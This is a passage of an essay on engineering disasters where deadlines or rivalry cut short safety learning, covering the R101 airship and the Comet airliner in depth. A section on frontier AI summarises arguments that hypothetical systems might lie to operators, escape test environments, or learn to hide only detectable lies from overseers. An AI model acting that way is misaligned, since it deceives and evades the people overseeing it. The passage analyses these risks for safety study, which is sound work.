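# Engineering disasters where competition or deadlines cut short safety learning, and what they show about AI

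## How engineers learn from failure, and how haste can interrupt it

Engineers can't work out on paper every way a new machine might fail. Much of making it safe therefore depends on safety learning, which means finding out how it can fail, through tests, warnings and accident investigations, and changing the design before more people come to harm.

Learning from failure takes time, and in several well-known disasters a rival or a deadline is commonly said to have left too little of it. These include the British airship R101, which crashed in 1930; the Comet, the first jet airliner in service, two of which broke up in the air in 1954; the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision; the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986; the Samsung Galaxy Note 7, a 2016 phone whose batteries caught fire; the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner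 that crashed in 2018 and again in 2019; and Uber's self-driving test car, which killed a pedestrian in 2018. The evidence that haste played this role is much stronger in some cases than in others.

People have recently begun to ask the same question about AI. A handful of companies compete hard to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some writers argue that these companies will rush ahead despite their own warnings in the same way. Others expect commercial self-interest to stop them.

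### From the first test to the return to use

Engineers learn about safety in seven steps: they test, get a warning, investigate, diagnose the problem, fix it, check the fix, and return the product to use. They test before release because a failure on a test rig does little harm. They look especially hard for single points of failure, which are parts that can each bring down the whole system by failing alone. Some products, such as airliners, also need certification, a regulator's formal finding before use that the design meets safety rules.

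No test programme finds every problem, so engineers learn about the rest from use, through odd wear on a part, customer complaints, near misses and crashes. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, a British charity, advises organizations to prepare to learn from all of these, including near misses as well as accidents that hurt someone (RoSPA, 2015).

When the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, is notified of an accident, it decides whether to investigate. If it does, it gathers facts on site, analyzes them, determines a probable cause and issues a final report. It then presses others to adopt its recommendations. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* explains that these phases overlap. Investigators may return to the manufacturer with new questions after studying engine data, so a diagnosis can change late.

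This process is slow. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, asks the investigating state to publish its final report within twelve months if possible, and otherwise to publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. Someone therefore has to decide whether people may keep using the machine, long before anyone knows for certain what is wrong with it. A grounding is an order or decision to stop flying an aircraft type until engineers understand or fix the fault. A recall serves a similar purpose for goods that customers already have. The maker calls them back, voluntarily or on a regulator's order, for repair, replacement or refund. An interim measure lets people keep using the product, with a step that should keep it safe while engineers prepare the permanent fix.

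In American aviation, much of this happens through airworthiness directives, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* defines them as legally enforceable rules to correct an unsafe condition in a product. A directive can order a repair or, according to *Airworthiness Directive* in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, set conditions or limits under which the aircraft may keep flying. Such conditions and limits suit a fault that engineers only partly understand, but their safety depends on how good that understanding is.

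Then someone has to check the fix. The 737 MAX's return to service shows how much work a thorough check can involve. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) lists a certification flight test in the week of 29 June 2020, a final audit on 14 September, a public comment period on the design changes, which closed a week later, and a review of pilot training by the FAA and foreign authorities. The order lifting the grounding came on 18 November, almost five months after the flight test. Meanwhile, the FAA declined to guess at a date and said it would lift the grounding only once its experts were satisfied, a position that is easier for a regulator to take than for a company whose aircraft are sitting idle.

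### Where haste cuts in

Haste can interrupt the process before release, when a manager drops a test, shortens it, or schedules it too late for a bad result to change the design. These omissions are hard to reconstruct afterwards because there is no record of a fault that nobody looked for.

A deadline can also affect how people judge a warning. Most warnings are ambiguous. If an engineer reports that a part looks doubtful, for example, waiting will certainly delay the work by a week, while going ahead will do harm only if the engineer is right. As the deadline gets closer, it becomes more tempting to interpret the warning sign as harmless.

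After a first failure, people may keep a product in use during the inquiry because it is still earning money or its flights are already on sale. The same pressure may lead them to settle on the first plausible cause and fix that. A wrong diagnosis can do more damage than an open question, because everyone relaxes. Even without hurry, the remedy may not address the cause. Patient Safety Learning's *What you find is not always what you fix* summarizes a study by Lundberg and others, which starts from earlier findings that cognitive and political biases pull remedies away from the causes investigators identified.

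"Haste" covers several motives. Competitive pressure is the incentive to act sooner or more cheaply because a rival may otherwise take customers, contracts or prestige. Schedule pressure is pressure to meet a date, whether it was set by a rival or by something else, such as a minister's travel plans. Cost-cutting can happen in a monopoly with no deadline. Political rivalry, between governments or between a public programme and a private one, can produce a race even when nobody is selling anything. These differences matter for the remedy. A truce among competitors, for example, would relieve competitive pressure but would not move a fixed launch date.

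In practice, competition, deadlines and cost pressure occur together, and official accounts tend not to separate them. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* cites one report's conclusion that "schedule, cost, and production pressures" at Boeing compromised safety. That may well be right, but it doesn't establish how much of the pressure came from a rival. One rough way to separate the motives is to ask whether the deadline or the budget would have been the same without the rival.

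### Four questions to ask of every case

To say that competition or a deadline caused a disaster is to make several claims at once, and each needs its own support.

1. *What rival or deadline set the pace?* Almost everyone who has built anything has been under pressure. The charge needs a particular competitor or a particular day.
2. *Which test, warning or inquiry did people cut short?* A rushed project that completed all its tests and answered all its warnings may be unpleasant to work on, but it hasn't lost any safety learning.
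3. *What evidence links the two?* Teams also skip tests out of thrift, ignorance or honest confidence. The best evidence is a document from before the accident in which someone gives the rival or the date as the reason. The mere fact that a deadline and an omission fell in the same month is weak.
4. *Would the missing step have prevented the harm?* Some tests would have passed the faulty machine, and some inquiries would have reached the wrong answer with another six months in hand.

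A case can meet most of these criteria and still not qualify. Suppose a firm racing a competitor skips a vibration test, says why in a memo, and then loses an aircraft to a fault that no vibration test could have revealed. The firm behaved badly, but the race did not cause the crash.

### What the evidence can prove

Official inquiries are usually the best source on what broke, because they have the wreckage and the specialists. The NTSB lets manufacturers and operators help gather facts. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, it bars lawyers from the investigation and excludes outside parties from the analysis and writing, though they may submit proposed findings of cause.

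Inquiries are weaker at establishing motive, partly by design. International rules make prevention the sole objective of an air accident investigation and exclude blame and liability, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains, and the American regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation* takes the same approach. An investigator can therefore do the job properly without asking about commercial pressure. Investigators also have no natural place to stop, since they can trace a cracked part to a design choice, then to a budget, then to a board meeting. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, call the choice of stopping point arbitrary and argue that the causes an inquiry stresses depend heavily on what its investigators already assume about how accidents happen. An inquiry's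 failure to mention competition is therefore poor evidence that competition played no part, while an inquiry that set out to study management will tend to find causes there.

Court records fill some of the gap, because a court can force a company to hand over its memos and make its managers answer questions under oath. A lawyer writing in AOPA's *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation* says that in most of his cases his side has more time and resources than the NTSB to find the cause. He has an interest in saying so, and he says it applies especially to small aircraft. American law also keeps the board's conclusions about cause out of civil damages suits, so a verdict doesn't simply repeat the official report. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a judge enforcing this rule. But lawyers choose documents to win, and a jury decides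 who pays, which is a narrower question than why the accident happened.

Memoirs can reveal what a meeting felt like and who was afraid of whom, but their writers know how the story ended and usually have a reputation to defend. Journalists often reach insiders whom an inquiry never called, sometimes years before the official records are released. However, readers can't always check the source, and journalists may look for a villain and a turning point to make a good story. Both kinds of account can suggest a link between a deadline and a skipped test, but neither should be the only evidence for it if documents from the time exist.

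Hindsight bias affects all four kinds of record. Once people know the outcome, they tend to see earlier warnings as clearer than they were. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a doctor sued for missing a tumour on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A second doctor, who has seen a later X-ray with an unmistakable growth, testifies that the first should have spotted it. Roese and Vohs distinguish three forms of the bias, which are misremembering one's own forecast, believing that the event had to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it. The bias is stronger when the story is more coherent, so people reading a well-told account of a disaster are more prone to it.

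The classic evidence for hindsight bias is a set of three experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. As PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005) summarizes them, people who learned an outcome came to see it as having been relatively inevitable. Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures (both also looked at depressive symptoms, and may come from one project). In another experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the likelihood of the actual outcome at about 59% when judging with hindsight and about 49% when then told to judge as if in foresight. A ten-point difference is enough to make a worrying memo look damning, but too small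 to justify dismissing every warning as an illusion.

A related distortion affects blame. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, repeated a 20-person experiment with 692 people and found that people rate the same decision more harshly if it turns out badly.

Accident inquiries also give a skewed sample of both warnings and hurried projects. After an accident, investigators find the one memo that was right. The essay *Hindsight bias* uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. The authorities probably had minor warnings of an al-Qaeda plot, but they probably also had warnings of a great many things that never happened. The fair test of a manager who ignored a warning is how much time and money it would have taken to act on every warning that looked equally serious that year. Projects that hurried without having an accident rarely get an inquiry.

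Engineers can still learn from old disasters. Roese and Vohs consider it sensible to use knowledge of the outcome to plan the next design, but a mistake to use it to judge what someone ought to have known at the time. They also report that considering other possible causes reduces hindsight bias, which is the main purpose of the four questions.

### The argument about AI, and the opposite expectation

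Even if AI improves gradually and weaker systems first misbehave in visible, survivable ways, developers who fear losing to rivals may not stop to learn from what they see. This argument, which draws on engineering disasters, doesn't depend on a sudden leap in capability, too fast for anyone to react, on which much worry about AI once centred.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith discusses early, containable cases of AI agents seeking power their makers never meant them to have. He calls these cases "warning shots". A system might lie to its operators, for example, or break out of a test environment. He thinks it overoptimistic to rely on such warnings. Recognizing a problem doesn't solve it, and a quick patch can hide the fault, since a system penalized for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that people detect. More capable systems may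 also give fewer warnings, because they can better predict what their makers would catch. And some developers may press on regardless because they think the risk is small or the potential gain is large, which puts pressure on cautious developers to do the same. The history of aircraft and cars is most relevant to this last claim, about people and companies.

There is still little direct evidence that competition makes AI development less safe. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race against an opponent, and those who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The players had no regulator, customers or lawyers, so AI companies may behave differently. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that commercial and national rivalry leads laboratories to treat safety work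 as something that slows them down, but this interpretation depends on evidence about particular companies.

The opposing view is that companies will correct faults because faults cost them money. Carlsmith himself writes that if engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed up, we would expect to see people not flying, rather than people dying in crashes all the time. He puts the direct cost of the 737 MAX crashes (which he misdates to 2017) at about $20 billion, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Drug companies compete fiercely to be first, but he sees no race to the bottom on safety there, possibly because markets, regulation and liability have raised minimum standards. He also quotes Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, who expects that if progress is gradual, people would notice a serious fault well before a catastrophe and would not continue with systems that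 kept failing.

One expert consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expected market forces to push firms to release models even when they understood internally that outsized harm was probable. Another comment was that developers will want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979, because they fear how the public and regulators would respond. That fear could give rivals a shared interest in one another's safety, since a single accident can drive customers away from a whole industry.

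The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because much of the disagreement is about timing. Boeing's enormous losses came after the crashes. The prospect of such losses protects people only if managers think it likely enough when they decide whether to run one more test or keep a product in use. Carlsmith notes that some decisions, such as recalling a product, can be quick. Diagnosis usually takes longer, and managers who know that an accident would ruin their company can still conclude, from a hurried reading of an unclear warning, that there won't be one.

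## The airship R101, 1924–1930

In the early 1920s, people travelled from Britain to India by sea. Aeroplanes could fly only 300 to 500 miles, by day, and their engines were unreliable, while rigid airships had already carried people across the Atlantic. In May 1924 Britain's first Labour government approved the Imperial Airship Scheme to link Britain by air with India, Canada, Australia and South Africa. Lord Thomson, the Secretary of State for Air, championed the scheme. He lost office that November and returned in June 1929.

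The engineering firm Vickers wanted to build six airships commercially. The Air Ministry instead ordered two prototypes to one specification, according to *The R.101 story* (Davison, 2015), which draws on letters, diaries and official files. A Vickers subsidiary at Howden in Yorkshire would build R100 on conventional lines for a fixed price. The ministry's own Royal Airship Works at Cardington, near Bedford, would build R101 and try out as many new ideas as possible. Joint flight trials would then identify the best features of both for a later fleet. *Flight Testing the Titanic* (Gratton, 2014) records their nicknames, the "capitalist" and "socialist" airships, though the government paid for both.

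### Why R101 could not lift its load

A rigid airship has a skeleton of metal girders, a fabric cover and a row of gasbags inside. The hydrogen in the bags weighs much less than the air it displaces, and the difference is the gross lift. In R101 this came to about 68 pounds for every thousand cubic feet of gas. The useful lift is the gross lift minus the weight of the ship, and it has to carry the fuel, water ballast, crew and passengers. The crew can drop ballast to rise or release gas to descend, but they can't replace lost gas in flight. A ship that has become too heavy can still hold its height if it keeps up speed and flies nose-up, because the hull then works a little like a wing.

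R101 first flew on 14 October 1929, and it was far too heavy. The structure weighed 110.1 tons against a planned 90, and the gas lifted 3.4 tons less than expected. In the May 1931 Commons debate on Ramsay MacDonald's *Statement by the Prime Minister*, Sir Samuel Hoare, air minister for most of the 1920s, said that useful lift had fallen from a planned 60 tons to about 35 because he and his officials had repeatedly raised the safety factors. Hoare had an interest in attributing the weight to safety, but Vincent Richmond, R101's chief designer, had given much the same explanation in January 1930, citing the stricter strength rules introduced after the airship R38 broke up in 1921. The diesel engines also added weight. They weighed over 17 tons, while R100's petrol engines weighed under 9. The airship staff had insisted on diesel because petrol vapour ignites easily in tropical heat.

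### The rebuild and McWade's warning

In November 1929 Reginald Colmore, who ran airship development at Cardington, proposed to remove weight, let out the wiring that held the gasbags, and cut the ship in two to insert a 45-foot bay with an extra gasbag. Thomson agreed. He gave up the plan to fly to India early in 1930 and asked for every effort to be made to go at the end of September, with 55 tons of useful lift. According to *Cause of the Loss of R.101* (1931), a summary of the official findings, the first two changes gained 5.7 tons and the new bay 8.6, which brought useful lift to 49.3 tons.

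The builders let out the wiring around the gasbags, which seemed an easy way to gain about three tons of lift. Michael Rope, Richmond's assistant, had designed this harness to keep each bag clear of the girders, so the builders had seen no harm in leaving the threaded ends of bolts pointing inwards. With longer wires, the bags swelled against the bolts. Richmond searched the bags on 1 July 1930, found a very large number of holes, and ordered extensive padding.

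Two days later Frederick McWade, the government's airworthiness inspector at Cardington, wrote to the Air Ministry that the bags were rubbing at thousands of points. He said padding was the usual remedy in isolated cases but very unsatisfactory on this scale, because it would work loose as the bags moved and trap damp against the metal. He would not recommend extending the ship's permit to fly until someone dealt with the problem, even if that meant taking the bags out. Colmore replied that padding was a satisfactory way to prevent holes, and he and his superior at the ministry, Sir John Higgins, overruled McWade.

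Colmore may have been partly right. Gratton puts the leakage at 50,000 to 90,000 cubic feet a day before the last rebuild and 20,000 to 30,000 after it. At the later rate, the ship would lose less than a ton of lift a day. On the next trial flight the crew even had to release gas before landing. None of this shows how well the padding would hold in a storm, when the bags would move much more.

The outer cover was also a problem. Noel Atherstone, the first officer, wrote in his diary on 2 July that fabric from the top of the ship tore like paper. A note sent to Richmond and Colmore in June had warned that the covers of both airships seemed to have no margin of safety in rough air. Its writer asked whether "the need to fulfil public expectation" justified the risk of a long overseas flight. According to Davison, nobody passed the note to the ministry or quoted it at the later inquiry. Staff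 at Cardington replaced most of the cover but left some of the original fabric near the nose.

### One trial, and then India

Colmore's programme, dated 11 July, scheduled the ship to be ready on 22 September, with no allowance for unforeseen delays. Thomson accepted this but added, "I must insist on the programme for the Indian flight being adhered to". On 29 August he and his officials agreed to try to leave by 4 October.

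Bad weather then kept the finished ship in its shed until 1 October. The captain, Carmichael Irwin, had planned a 24-hour trial with long periods at high speed, followed by a full structural inspection. The flight lasted 16 hours 51 minutes. A faulty oil cooler ruled out the full-speed test, and nobody carried out the inspection. Sir Hugh Dowding, who had just succeeded Higgins and knew little about airships, was on board, and according to one file, the crew may have come home early so that he could attend a meeting. Dowding later testified that he had told Colmore to run the full-speed test on the way to India. Colmore's widow protested to the inquiry that the minutes recorded only a question or suggestion. The radio messages gave no sign that the crew had run the test.

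The paperwork was equally late. On 18 September the two outside experts on airworthiness, Leonard Bairstow and Sutton Pippard, asked what would happen if the ship pitched nose-down with one gasbag deflated. In his reply on 24 September, Richmond admitted that Cardington had no reliable way to estimate the load from a vertical air current. The ministry issued the permits for the flight just before departure.

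R100 flew for longer before its long voyage than R101 did in its final form. By the end of 1929 R100 had flown only 12 hours to R101's 74, but it then made an endurance flight of about 50 hours and went through the trials its contract required before crossing to Montreal and back in the summer of 1930. R101 flew its 74 hours before it was enlarged and its gasbags were loosened, and the enlarged ship left for India with less than 17 hours in the air. R100's voyage still came close to failure. Turbulence over the St Lawrence ripped fabric on its fins and elevators, and it came home with one engine disabled.

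### The crash and the Simon inquiry

R101 left Cardington at 6.36 on the evening of 4 October with 54 people on board, including Thomson. The four o'clock forecast was for winds of 20 to 30 miles an hour over northern France. Soon after departure, a new forecast gave winds of 40 to 50 miles an hour at 2,000 feet. No British rigid airship had flown over land in weather that bad. George Scott, the senior flying official aboard, could have turned back but continued.

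The last minutes are known mainly from six survivors, none of whom was in the control car. Shortly after two in the morning, near Beauvais, the airship dived steeply for perhaps half a minute, levelled out briefly, then dived again into the ground, according to the official report extracted in The National Archives' *R101 airship disaster*. The impact was gentle enough that most people might have lived, but the hydrogen caught fire at once and 48 of the 54 aboard died.

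Sir John Simon, a barrister and politician, chaired the inquiry with two expert assessors and heard 42 witnesses. In *Report of the R.101 inquiry*, Simon (1931) concluded that the immediate cause was a substantial loss of gas from one or more forward bags, probably after the cover ripped near the nose. He also found that the ship would not have started that evening if reasons of public policy had not made it seem highly desirable, but he named no culprit. Colonel Moore-Brabazon, one of the assessors, was blunter in private notes headed "Blame", which listed the subordination of technical problems to political pressure, the shortened trials, and the lack of anyone in the ministry strong enough to veto a flight. He later congratulated Simon on a report that had "offended nobody". The public report therefore explains the mechanics of the crash better than it explains who applied the pressure.

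Even the mechanical cause of the crash is partly inferred. Philip Teed, an R100 engineer who also had responsibilities at Cardington, thought the cover might have stayed whole while rows of small chafing holes in a gasbag suddenly joined up and emptied it. If so, the fault McWade had identified destroyed the ship, whereas if Simon was right, the old fabric at the nose mattered more. Teed was a friend of Irwin and had agreed to protect his reputation at the inquiry, but he fairly objected that nobody had physical evidence of a torn cover, since the fire had burnt nearly all the fabric.

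### Shute and his critics

Much of the popular story of a race between the two teams comes from *Slide Rule* (1954), the memoir of the novelist Nevil Shute. Shute, whose full name was Nevil Shute Norway, had been chief calculator on R100, so he knew the engineering well but also had reason to favour his own team's work.

Some of what Shute wrote is wrong. He claimed that in five years neither designer visited the other's works or wrote to the other about their common problems. In July 1927 Richmond sent Barnes Wallis, R100's designer, details of R101's new gas valve, and Wallis wrote back praising its ingenuity. Colmore and Scott also arranged to visit Howden that October. Shute complained that Cardington had spent £40,000 on a section of airship only to scrap it. Alfred Pugsley, who worked at Cardington, explained that it was a test piece, which engineers used to measure strains and try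 out the gasbag wiring before they built the ship.

Some of the people who corrected Shute's account had loyalties of their own. Pugsley was on the Cardington staff, as was Thomas Cave-Browne-Cave, who worked on R101's engines and called Shute's account unreliable. Sir Peter Masefield, whose *To Ride the Storm* (1982) is the fullest history, relied heavily on Cardington veterans, and Rope's son helped with Davison's review. Gratton, a flight-test specialist, has no stake in the quarrel but is careless with some details, such as saying that the ship left early on 4 October instead of in the evening. The letters of 1927 are better evidence on the point about contact than any of these people's accounts.

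Shute also tells of a proposal to postpone both ships' long flights. If either team refused for fear of losing face, that would tie the rivalry directly to the lost testing time. But the requests for delay that Davison documents are different. Colmore and Sir Sefton Brancker, the director of civil aviation, were among those who asked Thomson to put off the India flight until there were more mooring masts along the route, and Thomson refused. In 1933 Shute wrote that it had not been prudent for either airship to attempt a long flight at that stage, which supports his view of the risk but not his story of a joint proposal. Without a document from 1930, that story should carry little weight.

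### The rival or the minister's diary?

One official file describes "a great deal of jealousy" between the commercial and Air Ministry camps, and R100's success in Canada can't have made it easier for Cardington to ask for another year. But the timetable didn't depend on this rivalry. A plan made in January 1928, before either ship had flown, already assigned Canada to R100 and India to R101. When Thomson argued for the India flight, he said he wanted to tell the Dominions "we have done Canada and we have done India", counting R100's flight as a success for his own programme.

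Thomson's personal timetable is much better documented. The Imperial Conference was meeting in London that autumn, and Cave-Browne-Cave thought the fatal mistake was insisting on getting Thomson to India and back in time to address it. Dowding remembered that Thomson was absolutely confident he would be back on the 20th. Thomson also hoped to become Viceroy of India, which made a triumphant arrival attractive. He had promised publicly that nobody would rush the ship, and Masefield believed he would have accepted a 12-hour delay if his officials had asked for one. Masefield may be right, but the officials had Thomson's insistence on the date in writing, and Colmore did not always pass bad news upwards.

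On the first of the four questions, a minister's deadline set the pace, and the rival ship at most added to the pressure. On the second, Cardington shortened the only trial of the rebuilt ship, left out the full-speed run and the inspection, and responded to McWade's warning by adding padding.

The evidence that the conference deadline cut testing short is strong, though not complete. Thomson's July note and Colmore's programme, which made no allowance for delay, were both written before the crash. The oil cooler and the weather also played a part, and there is no surviving order to skip a test because of the conference. But without a date to meet, the crew could have repaired the cooler and flown again the following week.

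It is much less certain whether the missing steps would have saved the ship. A full-speed run in calm air might have passed without incident, and an inspection might have missed weak fabric at the nose. New fabric there would probably have helped if Simon was right about the cause, and new or refitted gasbags would probably have helped if Teed was right. Waiting a day for better weather would very likely have prevented this crash, but the ship would still have been untested when it met its first storm somewhere else on the way to India.

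## The Comet jet airliner, 1949–1954

Unlike R101, which left for India after a single incomplete trial, the Comet was tested well beyond what any country's rules required. Even so, two of the jet airliners, made by the British company de Havilland, broke up in the air within three months. The evidence of haste is stronger for the time between those accidents, when the Comet went back into service before anyone knew why the first of the two had crashed.

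### The lead over American makers

After the Second World War, American companies seemed certain to dominate the airliner market. The American Douglas DC-3 had carried 90% of the world's airline passengers in 1939, according to New Atlas' *The Comet, the 707, and the disaster that shaped the Jet Age*. Britain had invented its own jet engine, and a jet airliner offered a way to surpass the propeller aircraft that American firms built so well.

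De Havilland had built only military aircraft during the war and had to start again in the civil market. Its chief designer, Ronald Bishop, thought it would be a mistake to build another conventional airliner when the firm's experience with jet fighters could put it ahead of its competitors, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). Design work began in September 1946. In January 1947, the government and the state airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), agreed to buy the aircraft without waiting for a prototype.

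The first Comet prototype flew on 27 July 1949, and BOAC opened its passenger service on 2 May 1952. The Comet cruised at about 460 miles an hour, 100 faster than the fastest propeller airliner, and cut the journey from London to Tokyo from 86 hours to 36. Boeing did not roll out its own jet airliner prototype until 1954. Hansard (1953), the parliamentary record, records that in October 1953 Alan Lennox-Boyd, the minister responsible for aviation, told the Commons that the American authorities still wanted more information before accepting British certification of the Comet III, a planned later model.

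### What pressurization does to a cabin

The Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, to carry a worthwhile load far enough. The air there is too thin to breathe, so the cabin had to hold air at a higher pressure. The pressure inside was about 8¼ pounds per square inch higher than outside, a difference about 50% greater than in other airliners. Each flight pressurised and depressurised the cabin once, which is called a pressure cycle.

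Metal fatigue is the failure of metal under a repeated load that it could easily carry once. A small crack forms, often at a hole or flaw, and grows with each loading cycle until the remaining metal breaks. The higher the stress, the fewer cycles the metal survives. In a pressurized cabin, the skin can't carry tension across a window or hatch, so the load concentrates around the edges of the opening, especially at tight corners. Fatigue life also varies among cabins built to the same drawings. At high stress, the longest-lived may last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived.

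Contrary to a popular story, engineers knew about fatigue long before de Havilland designed the Comet. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* (2017) points out that Wilhelm Albert published an article on it in 1837 and that engineers identified fatigue failures on railways in the 1840s. De Havilland tested the Comet's wings for fatigue with the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government research centre at Farnborough, because gusts had caused early failures in the wings of other transport aircraft. But designers did not realize until about the middle of 1952 that a cabin might need similar precautions.

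### A test section that lasted too long

British rules required a cabin to withstand twice its working pressure without breaking, and one and a third times its working pressure without permanent distortion. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times its working pressure and tested it to double. The firm believed a cabin that passed such a test would not fail from fatigue at normal pressure. The Air Registration Board, which handled the technical side of British certification, agreed.

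De Havilland's engineers tested a 26-foot nose section and a 24-foot centre section. They pressurised the nose section about 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure, then about 2,000 times to slightly more than the working pressure. In June 1953, with Comets already in service, the Air Registration Board proposed a proper fatigue test of 15,000 cycles at more than the working pressure, to allow for variation between cabins. De Havilland responded by putting the already-tested nose section through another 16,000 cycles, but at roughly the working pressure, which left out most of that allowance.

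The skin cracked at a window corner in September 1953, after a total of about 18,000 cycles. This looked reassuring, because De Havilland expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in ten years, and in July none had made more than about 800.

The result was misleading because the engineers had earlier inflated the same section to double pressure. This permanently stretched the metal near the window corners, while most of the skin around it stayed elastic. When the pressure came off, the elastic skin sprang back and left the stretched patches in compression, so their peak tension at the next inflation was lower than in a new cabin. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* describes this as cold-working, which improved the metal's resistance to fatigue. No passenger Comet had been through a double-pressure test, so none had this protection.

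The same effect explains a dispute at the inquiry. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, averaged over two or three inches. The alloy broke at about 65,000. The RAE later estimated the stress at the edge to be about 43,000. De Havilland objected that its double-pressure test would then have produced 86,000 and broken the metal. But metal that stretches passes some of its load to the metal around it, so the peak stress was below 86,000, and the section survived with a longer fatigue life than before.

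The court called this at least a partial explanation. The nose section also ended in a stiff bulkhead instead of continuing into the rest of the fuselage, which may have changed the stresses around the nearby windows. Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, knew that the earlier overpressure might have lengthened the section's life, but he thought 18,000 cycles still left an ample margin. The court found his judgment reasonable given what engineers then knew. Testing a fresh section might well have revealed the weakness in 1953, but de Havilland would have had to build one.

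The court blamed the crashes on high stress around all the cabin's openings, which left too little margin for bolt holes and small flaws. The other popular story blames square passenger windows, but the Elba aircraft probably cracked first beside a bolt hole near the corner of a small window over a radio aerial in the cabin roof. The aircraft in the later tank test failed at the corner of an escape-hatch window, and nobody knows where the Naples aircraft failed. New Atlas goes too far in saying that window corners were not the source. De Havilland's remedy was thicker skin and redesigned openings.

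### Elba, the grounding and Naples

The first Comet to break up in flight crashed near Calcutta on 2 May 1953, killing 43 people. An Indian court blamed a violent storm, and the British court later saw no good reason to disagree.

On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP left Rome for London. It was climbing through about 27,000 feet when a radio message from the crew stopped mid-sentence. The aircraft fell into the sea off Elba, and all 35 people on board died. It had made 1,290 pressurized flights.

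BOAC voluntarily stopped its Comet passenger flights the next day, although the minister had not withdrawn the aircraft's certificate. Fatigue was among the first suspected causes. A newsreel of 15 January, Learning on Screen's *Comets grounded for Examination* (1954), described staff stripping down each aircraft and testing its parts for fatigue.

Charles Abell, BOAC's deputy operations director for engineering, chaired a committee with members from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board. They considered vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, fatigue, weak window panels and engine fires. They thought fire the most likely cause and ordered many modifications, including steel plate around the engines in case a turbine blade broke, although no blade in this type of engine had ever broken. Their only changes for fatigue were to the wing, where a prototype under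 test had cracked. Bishop and Harper still believed that the 18,000 cycles in the 1953 test had removed any doubt about the cabin, and this belief drew the committee's attention away from the part that had failed.

The committee also had little wreckage to examine. Its main theory was fire, but the engines only reached de Havilland's works on 21 March, two days before passenger flights resumed. The front of the cabin did not reach Farnborough until 15 April. In March nobody expected the navy to recover as much as it eventually did.

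On 5 March the Air Safety Board, a separate advisory body, told the minister that no known cause satisfactorily explained the Elba crash, and that the Calcutta crash might have had the same cause. But it recommended a return to normal service once the modifications were complete, because "everything humanly possible" had been done. The Air Registration Board also approved, and its chairman, Lord Brabazon, wrote that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". He had helped investigate R101 as Colonel Moore-Brabazon. He also sat on the Air Safety Board, and the Air Registration Board had members on Abell's committee, so the minister's advice was less independent than it looked.

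Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March. On 8 April, G-ALYY was flying from Rome to Cairo for South African Airways when it crashed into the sea near Naples, killing all 21 people on board. The aircraft had made only 900 pressurized flights. BOAC grounded the fleet that night, and this time the minister withdrew the certificate.

### The water tank at Farnborough

Both aircraft had crashed near the top of their climb, after about the same time in the air, and the modifications seemed to have ruled out many other causes. On 18 April Sir Arnold Hall, the RAE's director, decided to test a whole cabin for fatigue.

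His team put a retired airliner, G-ALYU, in a tank and filled both the tank and the cabin with water. Pumps raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights, while other equipment bent the wings as gusts would. The team used water because it hardly compresses, so the cabin would tear open without much violence. If it had been filled with air, it would have burst like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence.

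The test began in early June, and the cabin failed on 24 June. Algae in the water had stained part of the crack, which showed that that part had been there for several cycles before the final break.

| Cabin | Pressure cycles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's nose section | About 18,000 | Cracked in testing after earlier overpressure |
| G-ALYP | 1,290 | Lost off Elba, 35 deaths |
| G-ALYY | 900 | Lost near Naples, 21 deaths |
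| G-ALYU | 3,060, of which 1,830 in the tank | Failed in the tank |

Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not fully convinced. He thought that if a cabin typically lasted about 3,000 flights, two were unlikely to fail at around 1,000. Percy Walker, who ran the RAE's structures department, replied that the lives of the three aircraft differed by little more than three to one, well within the normal range of at least nine to one.

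In August, an Italian fishing boat recovered the piece of cabin roof with the aerial windows. Experts found signs of fatigue at the bolt hole, which supported the result of the tank test. The court had no doubt that fatigue had destroyed the Elba aircraft. It had almost no wreckage from the Naples crash, so it said only that the same cause was "at least possible" there.

### How far rivalry was to blame

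Lord Cohen, the judge who led the court, found that nobody deserved blame for letting the Comet fly again. Only one Comet accident was unexplained at the time, and airlines and regulators did not normally ground a whole type of aircraft for that. Experts had also dealt with every feature they then considered dangerous.

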